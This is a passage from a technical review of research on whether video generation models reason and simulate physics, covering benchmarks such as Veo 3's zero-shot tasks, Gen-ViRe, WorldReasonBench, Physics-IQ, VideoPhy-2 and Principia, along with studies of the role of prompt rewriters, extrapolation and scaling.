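which is the probability of the next state s, the next observation o and the reward r, given the current state and an agent's action a. Someone who prompts an ordinary video generator describes the whole clip in advance and can't intervene halfway through. The robot navigation model in Tong, Fan and colleagues' experiments came closer to this definition, since it predicted a different view for each movement.

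### Veo 3 and the best of ten tries

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, made the most influential case for video generators as reasoners. The researchers gave Google's Veo 3 a starting image and a written instruction for each of 62 tasks. The tests were "zero-shot", meaning that nobody had trained the model for these tasks. The researchers generated 12 videos per task and judged the results themselves.

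| Task | Successful videos |
|---|---|
| Removing blur from a photograph | 100% |
| Opening a jar with two robot hands | 100% |
| Getting a walnut out of an aquarium with a tool | 92% |
| Completing a 4 × 4 sudoku | 67% |
| Driving a robot to a marked area | 58% |
| Dropping objects on Earth | 50% |
| Fitting shapes into matching holes | 25% |
| Taking a mouse through a maze to some cheese | 17% |
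| Popping numbered bubbles in order | 8% |

Wiedemer and colleagues take any success rate above zero to suggest that the model has the ability, and a rate near 100% to show that it is reliable. The first standard is generous, since one success in 12 videos (8%) meets it. The walnut result is also much less impressive in detail. The person retrieved the walnut with a tool in 11 videos, but the tool passed through the glass in ten of them. Those ten are nearly right as film but fail as simulations, because the glass is what makes a tool necessary.

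Wiedemer and colleagues also ran seven larger tests, in most of which Veo made ten videos for each problem. They report pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has probability p of success and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In one test, Veo had to line up all the animals in a picture, between one and nine of them, and software checked the number. A picture counted as solved if any of ten attempts was right, so random guessing would score 69%, compared with 11% for a single guess. Veo 2, the previous model, scored about 69%. Veo 3 reached 93%, which is a real improvement but much closer to chance than a comparison with 11% would suggest.

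On 5 × 5 mazes, Veo 3 solved 78% within ten attempts and Veo 2 solved 14%. If all the mazes were equally hard, Veo 3 would need a success rate of only 14% per attempt to reach its score. If some were much easier than others, the rate per attempt would be higher. Choosing the best of ten attempts is fair for mazes, because a program can check whether a path crosses a wall, but it is less useful for problems where the user doesn't already know the answer. Scoring a video by its best frame has the same limitation. Wiedemer and colleagues did this in addition to scoring the last frame, because Veo tends to keep animating after it finishes a task.

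Veo 3 could not reliably handle more abstract changes. Shown an object before and after a change in colour or size, it could apply the same change to another object. With reflections and rotations, it scored below the 33% expected from guessing. Its scores also depended heavily on how the prompt was worded. On a task of completing symmetrical patterns, the best and worst prompts differed by 40 points for recognisable shapes and 64 points for random ones.

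The comparison with Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro is more favourable to video. Gemini beat Veo 3 on small mazes given as text, but fell behind on 9 × 9 mazes and struggled with any maze given as an image. Wiedemer and colleagues see this as an advantage of solving visual problems in a visual medium. Video wasn't always necessary, though, since Google's image editor Nano Banana matched or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes by producing a single image. It failed every irregular maze.

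### Scores across many generators

*Can World Simulators Reason?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Gen-ViRe, a benchmark for video generators. It has 72 prompts in six areas, and each of seven models made five videos per prompt. The prompts state a goal without explaining how to reach it. For example, a robot has to fetch paper towels from beside a coffee machine, and the model has to infer that the robot must move a stool that is in the way. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the videos against detailed criteria, and Liu and colleagues averaged the marks on a scale from 0 to 1.

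| Generator | Average | Abstract patterns | Rules and logic | Planning | Space and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 0.560 | 0.604 | 0.472 | 0.768 | 0.537 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 0.493 | 0.494 | 0.355 | 0.778 | 0.524 |
| Wan 2.5 | 0.490 | 0.412 | 0.411 | 0.702 | 0.536 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.486 | 0.440 | 0.451 | 0.722 | 0.550 |
| Seedance 1.0 Pro | 0.301 | 0.154 | 0.164 | 0.609 | 0.621 |
| Seedance 1.0 Lite | 0.279 | 0.087 | 0.256 | 0.572 | 0.532 |
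| Kling v1 | 0.198 | 0.071 | 0.057 | 0.443 | 0.359 |

Videos can earn partial marks, so Sora 2's score of 0.56 doesn't mean that it solved 56% of the problems. With 12 prompts in each area, small differences between models mean little. The pattern within the rows is more informative. Seedance 1.0 Pro has the best score for space and time and one of the worst for abstract patterns, while Sora 2 leads on abstract patterns and is in the middle for space and time. Simulating movement well and solving puzzles well evidently don't have to go together. Sora 2 also showed a dog walking through a closed glass door and an object moving without anyone touching it.

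Liu and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from one sudoku video, in which Sora 2 put a question mark in an empty cell and later moved the right number into place. They say Sora 2 is acquiring a genuine algorithmic ability. One video can't establish that, and Wiedemer and colleagues warn that Veo's sudoku solutions probably came from the language model that rewrites its prompts.

*WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui et al., 2026) tested newer models on a larger set of everyday situations. Each of its 436 cases has a starting image and a prompt, such as what happens when a chameleon crawls onto green leaves. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote five to seven questions with answers for each case, and human auditors checked a sample. Qwen3.5-27B then answered the questions based on each generated video and compared its answers with the correct ones.

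Some questions concern what is in the picture, and others concern the order of events or their causes. The main score gives extra weight to the second group:

Score = Acc^0.8 × s_dyn^0.2

Acc is the share of all questions answered correctly, and s_dyn is the average accuracy on questions about order and causes. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 had an Acc of 41.2% and an s_dyn of about 34.6%, which gives a weighted score of 39.8%. If it had been as accurate on order and causes as on the other questions, its score would have been 41.2%. The weighting therefore only mildly penalises a video that looks right but shows an impossible sequence of events.

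| Generator | Overall | World knowledge | People | Logic | Text and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 47.6 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 35.3 | 55.0 | 35.1 | 25.7 | 28.6 |
| Sora 2 | 34.3 | 36.9 | 44.7 | 25.9 | 37.3 |
| Kling | 32.7 | 42.2 | 32.5 | 22.4 | 35.7 |
| Wan 2.6 | 32.4 | 35.2 | 34.5 | 26.2 | 35.5 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 (best open model) | 17.9 | 21.6 | 8.1 | 12.7 | 24.2 |

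Logic was the hardest area for nine of the eleven models tested, including all five commercial ones. The open models, whose parameters anyone can download, scored about half as high as the commercial ones, and they fell further behind on the order and causes of events than on static content. The comparison left out newer generators such as Seedance 2.5 and Wan 3.0, so these scores may understate what the best systems can do.

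Wu, Cui and colleagues found that their scores ranked the generators much as 15 trained annotators did, with a correlation of 0.955. Some of that agreement reflects the gap between commercial and open models, which would appear on almost any measure. The annotators' ratings also gave 60% of the weight to visual appeal and consistency, so the agreement doesn't specifically validate the scores as a measure of reasoning.

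When the prompt included a hint explaining what should happen, the share of questions answered correctly rose from 35.1% to 45.4% for Sora 2. For the open models it rose by 10 to 15 points, a relative gain of 56% to 85%. So part of the difficulty is working out what happens next, which a language model can do in advance.

### Does the language model supply the answer?

Sora 2's results on written problems may also depend on reasoning done outside the video generator. In *Thinking with Video*, Tong, Mou and colleagues (2025) gave it school and university questions in a starting image and asked for a video that writes out the solution and says the answer aloud. Its spoken answers were right on 98.9% of GSM8K word problems and 92% of a sample from the harder MATH test. But the answers written in the final frame were right only 75.7% and 67.0% of the time, and Sora 2 had trouble producing a fully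 correct written solution. If it worked out the answers by writing the steps on screen, its answers should not be more accurate than its steps. Tong, Mou and colleagues suggest that the reasoning may come from the language model that rewrites the prompt.

Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Pixel is All You Need*. They made cards with a printed question and an empty answer box. The questions ranged from copying a string to arithmetic and general knowledge, and every card came with the same instruction to complete the task on it. They ran each system without a prompt rewriter, with one, and with the rewritten prompt after removing only the answer from it. The table gives the percentage of correct cards for some of the systems.

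| Generator | Card only | With rewriter | Answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-H3 (video) | 1.4 | 98.3 | 0.0 |
| Wan 3.0 (video) | 0.0 | 83.3 | not available |
| OmniWeaving (video) | 0.0 | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| Cosmos3 (video) | 0.0 | 13.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 (image) | 0.0 | 86.0 | 0.0 |
| FLUX.3-klein (image) | 0.0 | 83.4 | 0.0 |

The zeros in the first column are weaker evidence of poor reasoning than they seem, because most generators also scored zero on copying, which takes no reasoning. The video models often left the box empty. Engineers train these systems to draw what a prompt describes, so a vague instruction to complete a card may not produce an attempt.

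To deal with this, Chu and colleagues trained four image editors further on filling in the boxes. The editors then copied visible strings correctly 80% to 93% of the time, so they had learned the task, but they still scored between 0% and 2% on arithmetic and general knowledge, even on questions from their own training set. The answer was often available inside the system. When the researchers decoded the vectors that Qwen-Image-2.1's text encoder passes to its generator, the first token of the right answer was among the ten most likely for 140 of 150 factual questions, but the generator wrote none of those answers.

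Some engineers now build systems around this division of labour. *From Evaluation to Enhancement* (2026) presents a prompt rewriter that leaves the reasoning to a vision-language model, so that the video generator mainly has to render. *RULER-Bench* (2025) found that better prompts raised scores on rule-based tasks, but that video models still didn't follow rules reliably.

The rewriter explains much less of Veo's success on problems that are hard to put into words. Wiedemer and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the robot navigation, maze and symmetry tasks from the image alone, so a similar language model was unlikely to be giving Veo the solutions. Tong, Mou and colleagues also found that Sora 2 outscored language models on 1,050 "eyeballing" puzzles, which involve judging things like where a reflected ray of light will pass. Sora 2 scored 40.2%, against 35.1%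 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.7% for GPT-5 and 26.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also solved 13.3% of the mazes, while the three language models solved none.

Sora 2's spoken answers were more accurate than its on-screen answers on written problems but less accurate on the eyeballing puzzles, where they were right 28.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for the option it marked in most of the frames. Most likely, a language model supplied the answers to the written problems and the video generator supplied the answers to the spatial ones.

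The models have modest spatial ability, which repeated attempts make more useful. On one puzzle about connecting arcs, Sora 2 was right 68% of the time in a single attempt and 90% when the researchers took the most common answer from five videos. This method doesn't require knowing the right answer, whereas picking the best of Veo's ten attempts does.

### Frames and pictures as working steps

Wiedemer and colleagues compare the frames of a video to the written steps that help language models reason, and call the process "chain-of-frames". *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) disputes this account for diffusion models, which generate video by removing noise. It found that the reasoning happens mainly along the denoising steps. In a maze, several possible paths appeared at once in the early steps, the worse ones disappeared in the middle steps, and only one remained in the late steps. This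 makes sense for a generator that refines all its frames together, since no frame is finished before work on the next one begins.

A generator can instead make each frame from the ones before it. *ViDecide* (2026) compares causal models, which work this way and also decide when to stop, with generators that produce a clip of fixed length. The causal models did better on every benchmark. On FlowFree, a puzzle about joining coloured dots, the frame-by-frame version reached 77.9%. Two generators that other researchers had tuned on large collections of visual reasoning problems solved only 11.3% and 7.7% of a multi-step test. The causal models rarely broke the puzzles' rules, so being able to build on finished steps seems to matter more than having seen many puzzles.

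Chu and colleagues provide the best-controlled comparison, using small models trained from scratch with no text tokens, tokenizer or language model. The models are given a question printed on a canvas and draw the answer. One version draws the final canvas directly, while the other draws a series of canvases, adding a step each time and using the result as its next input. The table gives accuracy on unseen problems for models with 130 million parameters and equal training.

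| Task | Straight to the answer | Frame by frame |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 33.2% | 88.3% |
| Word problems | 1.2% | 78.6% |
| Trace a curve, then add the numbers on it | 17.0% | 49.2% |
| Calculate, then paint a region | 29.2% | 98.1% |

Training the direct version four times as long raised its scores on the last two tasks by no more than two points, although longer training let it catch up on two of the six tasks that Chu and colleagues compared. The steps helped only if the model was large enough to carry out each one. With 7.6 million parameters, the frame-by-frame version solved just 3.7% of the word problems. The frame-by-frame version was also trained on correct intermediate steps that the direct version never saw. Language models get a similar advantage from written reasoning, so the result shows that drawn steps can serve the same purpose as written ones, not that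 they are better.

Unified models, which both interpret and generate images, could in principle combine reasoning steps in text and in images. In Chu and colleagues' tests on the printed cards, reasoning in text before drawing the answer raised SenseNova's accuracy from 18.7% to 96.0%. Its picture was right 99% of the time when the written reasoning contained the answer and 10% of the time when it didn't. Three other unified models scored 12% or below even after reasoning in text, but they also did badly when the prompt told them exactly what to write, so their scores reflect poor lettering more than poor reasoning. The tests didn't have the models draw an intermediate picture and then look at it, so they don't show whether that would help on spatial problems, where it seems most likely to.

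The models without text tokens learned to solve word problems from pixels alone, which is evidence against the idea that reasoning requires a language model. They provide little support for grounding theories, because their training data was mostly printed text, which is form in Bender and Koller's sense, along with simple curves, dots and mazes. Chu and colleagues trained them on the same kinds of problem that they tested, and nothing in that training showed how objects behave. A test of grounding would train such a model on ordinary video before teaching it the word problems, then check whether it learned them faster than a model with no pretraining.

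## Physics errors in generated video

In 2024, OpenAI used sample videos to support its claim that video generators could become simulators of the world. Samples can't show whether a generator has learned how objects move or only what moving objects usually look like. Researchers have since tried to distinguish the two by timing falling balls in generated clips, comparing clips with film of real experiments, and checking whether a network assigns a lower probability to an impossible event than to a possible one.

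### Balls that obey exact laws

Companies rarely publish what their generators trained on, so outsiders can't tell which events are new to a generator. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, avoided this problem by training their own generators from scratch on videos from a two-dimensional simulator. Each video shows a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a ball flying sideways as it falls. The generators follow Sora's basic design. Each receives the first three frames, which are enough to work out a ball's speed, and produces the rest of a 32-frame clip.

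Software then locates the balls in every generated frame, calculates their velocities, and compares them with the simulator's:

error = (1 / (N × T)) × Σ |v − v̂|

N is the number of balls, T is the number of usable frames, v is the velocity in the generated clip, and v̂ is the true velocity. The sum runs over all balls and frames. Reading positions from pixels is slightly inexact, so even the simulator's own videos have an error of about 0.010.

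The generators were almost perfect within the range of speeds and sizes used in training. For a ball at constant speed, a network with 22.5 million parameters trained on 30,000 videos had an error of 0.022. One with 310 million parameters trained on 3 million videos had an error of 0.012, barely above the measurement floor. The larger network's error was 0.427 on balls that were faster, slower, larger or smaller than any in training, about 36 times its error within the training range.

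More data did not reliably help outside the training range. The error of a middle-sized network fell from 0.433 with 30,000 videos to 0.328 with 300,000, then rose to 0.358 with 3 million. A larger network, with 456 million parameters, did no better.

### A ball faster than any in training

The training speeds ran from 1 to 4 units per second, and the out-of-range tests went up to 6. Suppose a ball moves at 5 units per second in a world 10 units wide, and the video has ten frames per second. The three given frames show the ball at positions 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. Nothing pushes it, so it should keep moving half a unit per frame and reach 5.5 in the tenth frame.

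A network that had learned the law of inertia would continue this pattern at any speed, but one that copies the most similar training video has no example faster than 4. It would draw a ball that suddenly slows to 0.4 units per frame and reaches only 4.8 in the tenth frame. Each frame would look fine, but the ball would have lost a fifth of its speed for no physical reason.

The published average of 0.427 covers unusual sizes as well as unusual speeds, so it doesn't show how often fast balls slowed to a training speed. Other experiments give more direct evidence of copying. Kang and colleagues trained a network only on speeds close to 1 and close to 4, then gave it a ball moving at an intermediate speed. The ball tended to speed up or slow down towards one of the two training groups. In another experiment they trained on speeds from 2.5 to 4, and slower balls came out too fast. When they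 added mirror images of the training videos, so that balls travelled in both directions, some slow balls turned round just after the frames the network was given. Kang and colleagues call this "case-based" generalisation.

However, the networks did more than replay stored clips. When the researchers narrowed the gap in the training speeds, the networks generated correct motion at the missing speeds. In collisions, they handled new pairs of speeds well when the training pairs surrounded them, but badly otherwise.

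The networks also gave some features priority over others when matching new videos to their training examples. After training on red balls and blue squares, they immediately turned blue balls into blue squares and red squares into red balls, without exception in 1,400 tests. Colour took priority over size, size over speed, and speed over shape. Kang and colleagues suspect that this order reflects how many pixels each change affects, since turning a ball into a square alters only its edges, while recolouring it alters all of it. When the shapes were a ball and a ring, which differ in many more pixels, colour no longer always took priority. This fits with the training loss, which weights every part of the picture equally.

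Giving the networks the balls' starting condition in numbers or words did not help either. Numbers slightly increased the error outside the training range, and words increased it considerably. A lack of information about the starting speed therefore did not cause the networks' failures.

These networks had seen only cartoon balls, whereas a commercial generator has also trained on real footage. In at least one case, though, pretraining on real video didn't teach a network the law of inertia. Kang and colleagues further trained Stable Video Diffusion, an open generator from 2023, on the constant-speed videos. Its error was 0.051 inside the training range and 0.908 outside it, both worse than for a network trained from scratch. They attribute this to the difference between internet video and their simple scenes.

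### New combinations of familiar things

Predicting what happens at speeds beyond any seen before is a demanding test, and Kang and colleagues point out that scientists took centuries to formulate Newton's laws. But a child can predict what will happen in a new everyday situation by combining things already seen. To test for this ability, the researchers used a simulator in which a red ball and four other objects fall and collide. The four objects come from a set of eight, including jars, bars and balls, which gives 70 possible combinations. The networks trained on 6, 30 or 60 of these combinations, with 100,000 videos of each, and were tested on ten others.

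Ten people judged whether the generated clips obeyed physical laws. They rejected 67% of clips from the network trained on 6 combinations, 18% from the one trained on 30, and 10% from the one trained on 60. For combinations from the training set, they rejected 2% or 3%. In most of the rejected clips, objects vanished or rigid bars broke and re-formed on contact.

Kang and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than the number of videos. Their main comparison can't establish this, because the number of videos rose tenfold along with the number of combinations. But the result explains how a generator could look competent in almost every case without having learned a general law, since real footage covers an enormous number of combinations. Kang and colleagues doubt that any collection could cover them all, because speeds, angles and positions in the real world vary continuously.

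They also found cases where the image doesn't show enough detail to determine the outcome. If a ball is about a pixel narrower than a gap, the frame doesn't show whether it will fit, so the generated clip could look plausible and still be wrong. Bisk and colleagues used tight fits as their example of what a system should learn from seeing the world. A system can learn what a tight fit is that way, but at this resolution it can't always tell whether a particular object will fit.

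### Scoring clips of real events

Researchers testing real scenes have no simulator to supply the true speed, so they need another standard. Physics-IQ, introduced by Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) in *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?*, compares a generator's continuation of a filmed, controlled experiment with the recording of what happened. It has 396 videos of 132 scenes, including collisions and flowing liquids. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, object that this penalises any departure from a single recording, even when several outcomes are physically possible. For example, a tower of blocks might fall to the left in the recording and to the right in a generated video that also obeys the laws of physics.

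VideoPhy-2 (Bansal, Peng and colleagues, 2025) relies on ratings instead. Each clip is rated from 1 to 5 for physical common sense and, separately, for how well it follows the prompt. It passes only if both ratings are at least 4. The benchmark has 600 prompts about actions, including 180 harder ones. In *ProPhy*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran it on several open generators. The table gives the percentage of clips that passed.

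| Generator | Physical common sense | Follows the prompt | Both | Both, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1, 1.3 billion parameters | 57.8 | 30.0 | 24.8 | 5.6 |
| Wan2.1, 14 billion | 60.5 | 29.0 | 24.7 | 3.9 |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 61.3 | 27.7 | 23.1 | 5.6 |
| Cosmos | 54.6 | 26.2 | 22.6 | 4.0 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 67.2 | 29.0 | 22.3 | 5.0 |

Most failures on the combined score come from clips that don't show the requested action, so a low score isn't strong evidence of bad physics. Of the clips from the larger Wan2.1 that followed the prompt, 85% also passed on physics (24.7 out of 29.0). The physical common sense score can also be too high, because raters have little to fault in a clip where little happens.

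Morpheus (Zhang, Cherniavskii and colleagues, 2025) also starts from real experiments, but it checks the generated motion against physical laws, including conservation laws. For an object swinging without friction, for instance, the quantity

g × h + v² / 2

should stay the same throughout the swing, where g is the strength of gravity, h the object's height and v its speed. A test of this kind accepts any outcome that obeys the law. However, it needs heights in metres and speeds in metres per second, and a generated video supplies only pixels and frames. Thozhiyoor and colleagues note that such tests often have to estimate or assume the missing scale.

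### Objects that fall too slowly

The missing scale matters most for gravity. If a generated ball appears to drop 1.2 metres in 17 frames at 24 frames a second, it falls for 0.71 seconds. Since distance = ½ × g × time², g comes out at about 4.8 metres per second squared, half of Earth's 9.8. A real ball would land after about 12 frames. But the clip would be correct if the drop were really 2.5 metres, or if the clip were meant to be in slow motion.

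Thozhiyoor and colleagues dealt with this in an earlier study, *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (2025). According to Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *PhysWeep*, it found that generated objects accelerate too little, as if gravity were fixed at a value below Earth's. To rule out errors of scale and frame rate, the researchers also used two objects in one scene. Fall times must satisfy

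h₁ / h₂ = (t₁ / t₂)²

so a ball dropped from four times the height should take twice as long, whatever the size of the room or the speed of the film. The study's full title adds that the models "don't know Galileo's principle... for now".

### Two blocks on a ramp

Principia extends the two-object method to eight kinds of motion, including bouncing, sliding, rolling, swinging and pushing. For example, two blocks of different mass start together on identical ramps. Mass cancels out of the equation for sliding, so they should arrive together. One generated clip of a single block looks natural because viewers accept a wide range of speeds for one block. In a similar clip with two blocks, one arrives well before the other, and viewers can see the error by comparing them.

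The researchers filmed 401 scenes with carefully matched objects, then edited some of the images to vary the setting, for a total of 529. Each generator got the first frame and a written prompt. For most kinds of motion, software measures two quantities, F₁ and F₂, that should be equal and calculates

S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|)

Blocks that arrive after 20 and 30 frames score 1 − 10/50 = 0.8. The table gives scores for five of the eight kinds of motion and the average of all eight.

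| Generator | Falling | Sliding | Rolling | Swinging | Pushing blocks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2, 14 billion parameters | 0.540 | 0.709 | 0.729 | 0.519 | 0.017 | 0.419 |
| Gemini Omni Flash | 0.295 | 0.852 | 0.784 | 0.554 | 0.054 | 0.409 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.524 | 0.387 | 0.669 | 0.343 | 0.000 | 0.379 |
| Wan2.2, 5 billion | 0.220 | 0.307 | 0.470 | 0.346 | 0.067 | 0.205 |
| Cosmos-2.5, 14 billion | 0.365 | 0.319 | 0.171 | 0.380 | 0.015 | 0.199 |
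| Cosmos-2.5, 2 billion | 0.378 | 0.078 | 0.044 | 0.205 | 0.074 | 0.148 |

All six score around 0.8 on VBench, a standard test of visual quality, so how good a clip looks barely predicts how well it does here.

The lowest scores probably reflect more than mistimed motion. If every clip were equally wrong, a sliding score of 0.078 would mean that one block took about 25 times as long as the other. More likely, many clips scored close to zero, perhaps because an object never reached the end, even though the researchers removed clips without basically correct motion. The scores for pushing blocks are also odd. They are the share of scenes where the correct block travels further, so a generator that moved the blocks at random would score about 0.5. The benchmark shows that generated pairs of objects rarely move consistently, but an average of 0.42 doesn't measure how wrong a typical motion is.

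Thozhiyoor and colleagues also asked four vision-language models whether videos obeyed physical laws, using real recordings and simulated violations. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was right 66% of the time and the other three between 50% and 55%, while guessing would give about 50%. Benchmarks that use such a model as the judge are likely to miss such errors, which is one reason a clip can score well on realism and still break the law it depicts.

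### Asking for the gravity of Jupiter

A generator with wrong default physics could still change its physics when prompted. Khanbayov and Kurban tested this with six quantities, including gravity, bounciness and friction. For gravity, they gave a generator a picture of a disk and a prompt that placed it somewhere such as the Moon or Jupiter. Software tracked the disk in the generated video and calculated the gravity by fitting the law of motion to its path. On correct videos from a simulator, this method recovered the true values almost exactly.

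They then calculated how much the measured value changed when the requested value changed. A generator that followed the request would have a slope of 1, and one that ignored it would have a slope of 0. For falling disks, the three generators' slopes were −0.015 (LTX-Video), 0.070 (CogVideoX-5B) and −0.025 (DynamiCrafter).

CogVideoX produced smooth, convincing falls, but their speed depended on the seed, the number that sets the random noise from which a video starts. With one seed, gravity came out at about 11.4 metres per second squared whether the researchers asked for 5 or 15. With another, it was about 7.1. These average 9.25, close to Earth's 9.8, so a benchmark that averaged over seeds could rate the model's gravity as nearly correct. CogVideoX and DynamiCrafter both made balls bounce almost perfectly elastically, whatever bounciness was requested. In LTX-Video, most disks barely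 fell, even when the requested setting was Jupiter.

Neither usual explanation fits this behaviour. If the generators always used one default, such as Earth's gravity, every seed would produce the same physics. If they copied the nearest familiar case, as Kang and colleagues' networks did, the result would still depend on the request.

A vision-language model that rated the clips for plausibility did not detect the problem. It gave 5 out of 5 to a clip in which the disk's path dissolved into texture noise and 1 out of 5 to a clean fall.

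Khanbayov and Kurban acknowledge that their evidence is limited. Of the 18 combinations of generator and quantity, ten produced no clip that the software could analyse, and only five produced enough to estimate a slope. Of those five, only LTX-Video's falling disks were statistically equivalent to no response. The test scenes were plain drawings, unlike most training footage, and two of the generators already had newer versions. The finding that seeds determine physics may not hold for current systems, but any test of them should report results for each seed.

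### Separating what a network learned from what it draws

All these tests judge finished clips, and a clip can be wrong for two reasons. The network may have learned the wrong physics, or it may have learned the right physics and gone astray during sampling, the many small steps from noise to video. LikePhys (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities by skipping generation. It takes pairs of simulated clips, one of which breaks a physical law, and measures how well the network removes noise from each. The average error, or denoising loss, serves as a rough measure of how improbable the network makes a video:

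loss(x) ≳ −log p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the network implicitly assigns to video x. The loss is roughly an upper bound on the right-hand side, so it is an imperfect substitute, but the comparison is fair because both clips are evaluated the same way. A network that has learned the law should have a lower loss on the lawful clip. The method resembles experiments that measure infants' surprise at impossible events, and other researchers have applied the idea to V-JEPA, a model that predicts abstract summaries of video.

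In *YoCausal*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted this method to real footage by reversing 1,232 videos instead of simulating impossible events. They tested 13 open generators, including versions of Wan, CogVideoX, LTX-Video and HunyuanVideo. For each video, they added identical noise to the forward and reversed versions and counted how often the reversed one had the higher loss, which would be 50% of the time by chance.

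A network could score well on this by learning which way things usually move, without any grasp of cause and effect. A car driving backwards looks a little odd, but a vase that reassembles itself and repels the hammer reverses cause and effect as well. Xie and colleagues therefore had Gemini 3.0 Pro sort the videos by whether they show an obvious cause and effect, and calculated

causality index = (score on causal videos) − (score on the others)

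For example, if a network had the higher loss on 65% of reversed causal videos and 58% of the others, its index would be 0.07.

Several generators did reliably better than chance at telling forwards from backwards, but people did considerably better overall. Some generators scored below 50%, and Xie and colleagues say that LikePhys found something similar. LTX-Video and HunyuanVideo were among the best at this task but did poorly on the causality index. The index is a small difference between two noisy scores, and using labels from other vision-language models changed the rankings somewhat, so the order of individual generators is uncertain.

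The test involved no sampling, so if sampling were the only problem, these networks should have strongly preferred the lawful version. Their weak preferences suggest that much of the fault lies in what they learned, though this isn't certain because low-level features can dominate a denoising loss averaged over a whole clip. The scores still seem relevant to the finished videos. When people judged how plausible the causes and effects were in clips from the 13 generators, their ranking agreed with the benchmark's on about five of every six pairs of generators.

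### A lamp in an earthquake

A network may also have learned a law but apply it to the wrong starting conditions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, tested six recent open generators on a lamp that hangs from a shaking ceiling. The generators were Wan2.2, HunyuanVideo-1.5, Helios, Cosmos3-Nano, Kandinsky World Model 1.0 and SANA-Video 2.0. At first none could produce a normal swing, so the researchers trained each one further on 5,206 simulated lamp videos, using only the standard noise-removal loss. The motion follows

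θ″ + 2ζω θ′ + ω² sin θ = −(u″ / L) cos θ

θ is the lamp's angle, the dashes mark rates of change, u is the position of the ceiling, L the pendulum's effective length and ζ the damping. ω² is gravity divided by L. The right-hand side is the push from the earthquake.

For small swings, sin θ is nearly equal to θ, so narrow and wider swings take nearly the same time. For wide swings, sin θ is noticeably smaller than θ, so the force pulling the lamp back is less than proportional to θ and the swing takes longer. A swing of 60 degrees lasts 7.1% longer than one of 10 degrees. This lengthening is hard to learn from video because it accounted for only 0.74% of the lamp's movement in training, measured by squared displacement.

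When the researchers gave the generators two seconds of a correct swing and then released the lamp with the ceiling still, five of the six reproduced the longer period of wider swings. To check that the generators weren't copying the clip's rhythm, the researchers replaced the clip with a false swing whose timing didn't depend on its width, and the effect mostly remained. From a single still picture, only Wan2.2 reproduced it, with three of four seeds. HunyuanVideo's lamp, released at 60 degrees, didn't move. A still picture doesn't show speed, so the generator has to infer that the lamp starts at rest and is about to fall. HunyuanVideo had learned the law but failed to apply it from that starting point.

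This weakens the evidence from other benchmarks somewhat, because Principia and most of the PhysWeep tests require a generator to continue from a single picture. Some of the recorded errors may come from incorrectly inferring the starting state. But a simulator that can't infer the state from a picture is of limited use, whatever laws it has learned.

Li and colleagues also found behaviour that conflicts with the copying Kang and colleagues reported. The lamps' effective lengths ran from 0.81 to 1.51 metres in training. At test lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres, four generators nearly always produced swings whose timing matched a length outside the training range. Wan2.2's typical error was at most 6.3%, while the nearest training length was 14% to 17% away. This test was gentler than Kang and colleagues', though. A pendulum's period grows with the square root of its length, so the periods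 tested were only 7% or 8% outside the training range, whereas Kang and colleagues' fastest balls were 50% outside it.

General video pretraining seems to have helped. Two networks that Li and colleagues trained from scratch on the same videos had about half of Wan2.2's error on ordinary cases, and they also learned the lengthening. But they went beyond the training lengths in at most 18 of 36 tests, compared with all 36 for Wan2.2. When the picture contained three lamps, both networks merged them into one, as in every training video, while the pretrained generators kept them separate. Grounding theorists can count this in their favour, since experience of varied scenes made what the generators learned transfer to new cases. However, the transfer was from video to video, so it isn't evidence about reasoning in words.

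### Whether the errors shrink with scale

Supporters of video generators can reply that these errors reflect an early stage of the technology, and that larger networks with more data will make fewer of them. Several tests included two sizes of generator, so this claim can be checked.

| Test | Smaller generator | Larger generator |
|---|---|---|
| New combinations of objects, clips that people rejected | 24% (90 million parameters) | 10% (456 million) |
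| VideoPhy-2, clips passing on both marks, Wan2.1 | 24.8% (1.3 billion) | 24.7% (14 billion) |
| VideoPhy-2, hard prompts, Wan2.1 | 5.6% (1.3 billion) | 3.9% (14 billion) |
| Principia average, Wan2.2 | 0.205 (5 billion) | 0.419 (14 billion) |
| Principia average, Cosmos-2.5 | 0.148 (2 billion) | 0.199 (14 billion) |

In tests by Thozhiyoor and colleagues, the larger Wan2.2 did better than the smaller one on seven of the eight kinds of motion, and the larger Cosmos did better on five, although they write that a larger network doesn't improve physical consistency. The gain for Wan2.2 may not come entirely from size, because its two versions also differ in other ways, including the frame rate. VideoPhy-2 shows no gain from a tenfold increase in size, but it mostly measures prompt-following, and the drop on hard prompts was three clips out of 180. Wang and colleagues gained more by adding a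 component that learned from a vision-language model where in a scene physical events occur. It raised the smaller Wan2.1's score from 24.8% to 26.5% and CogVideoX-5B's from 22.3% to 26.7%.

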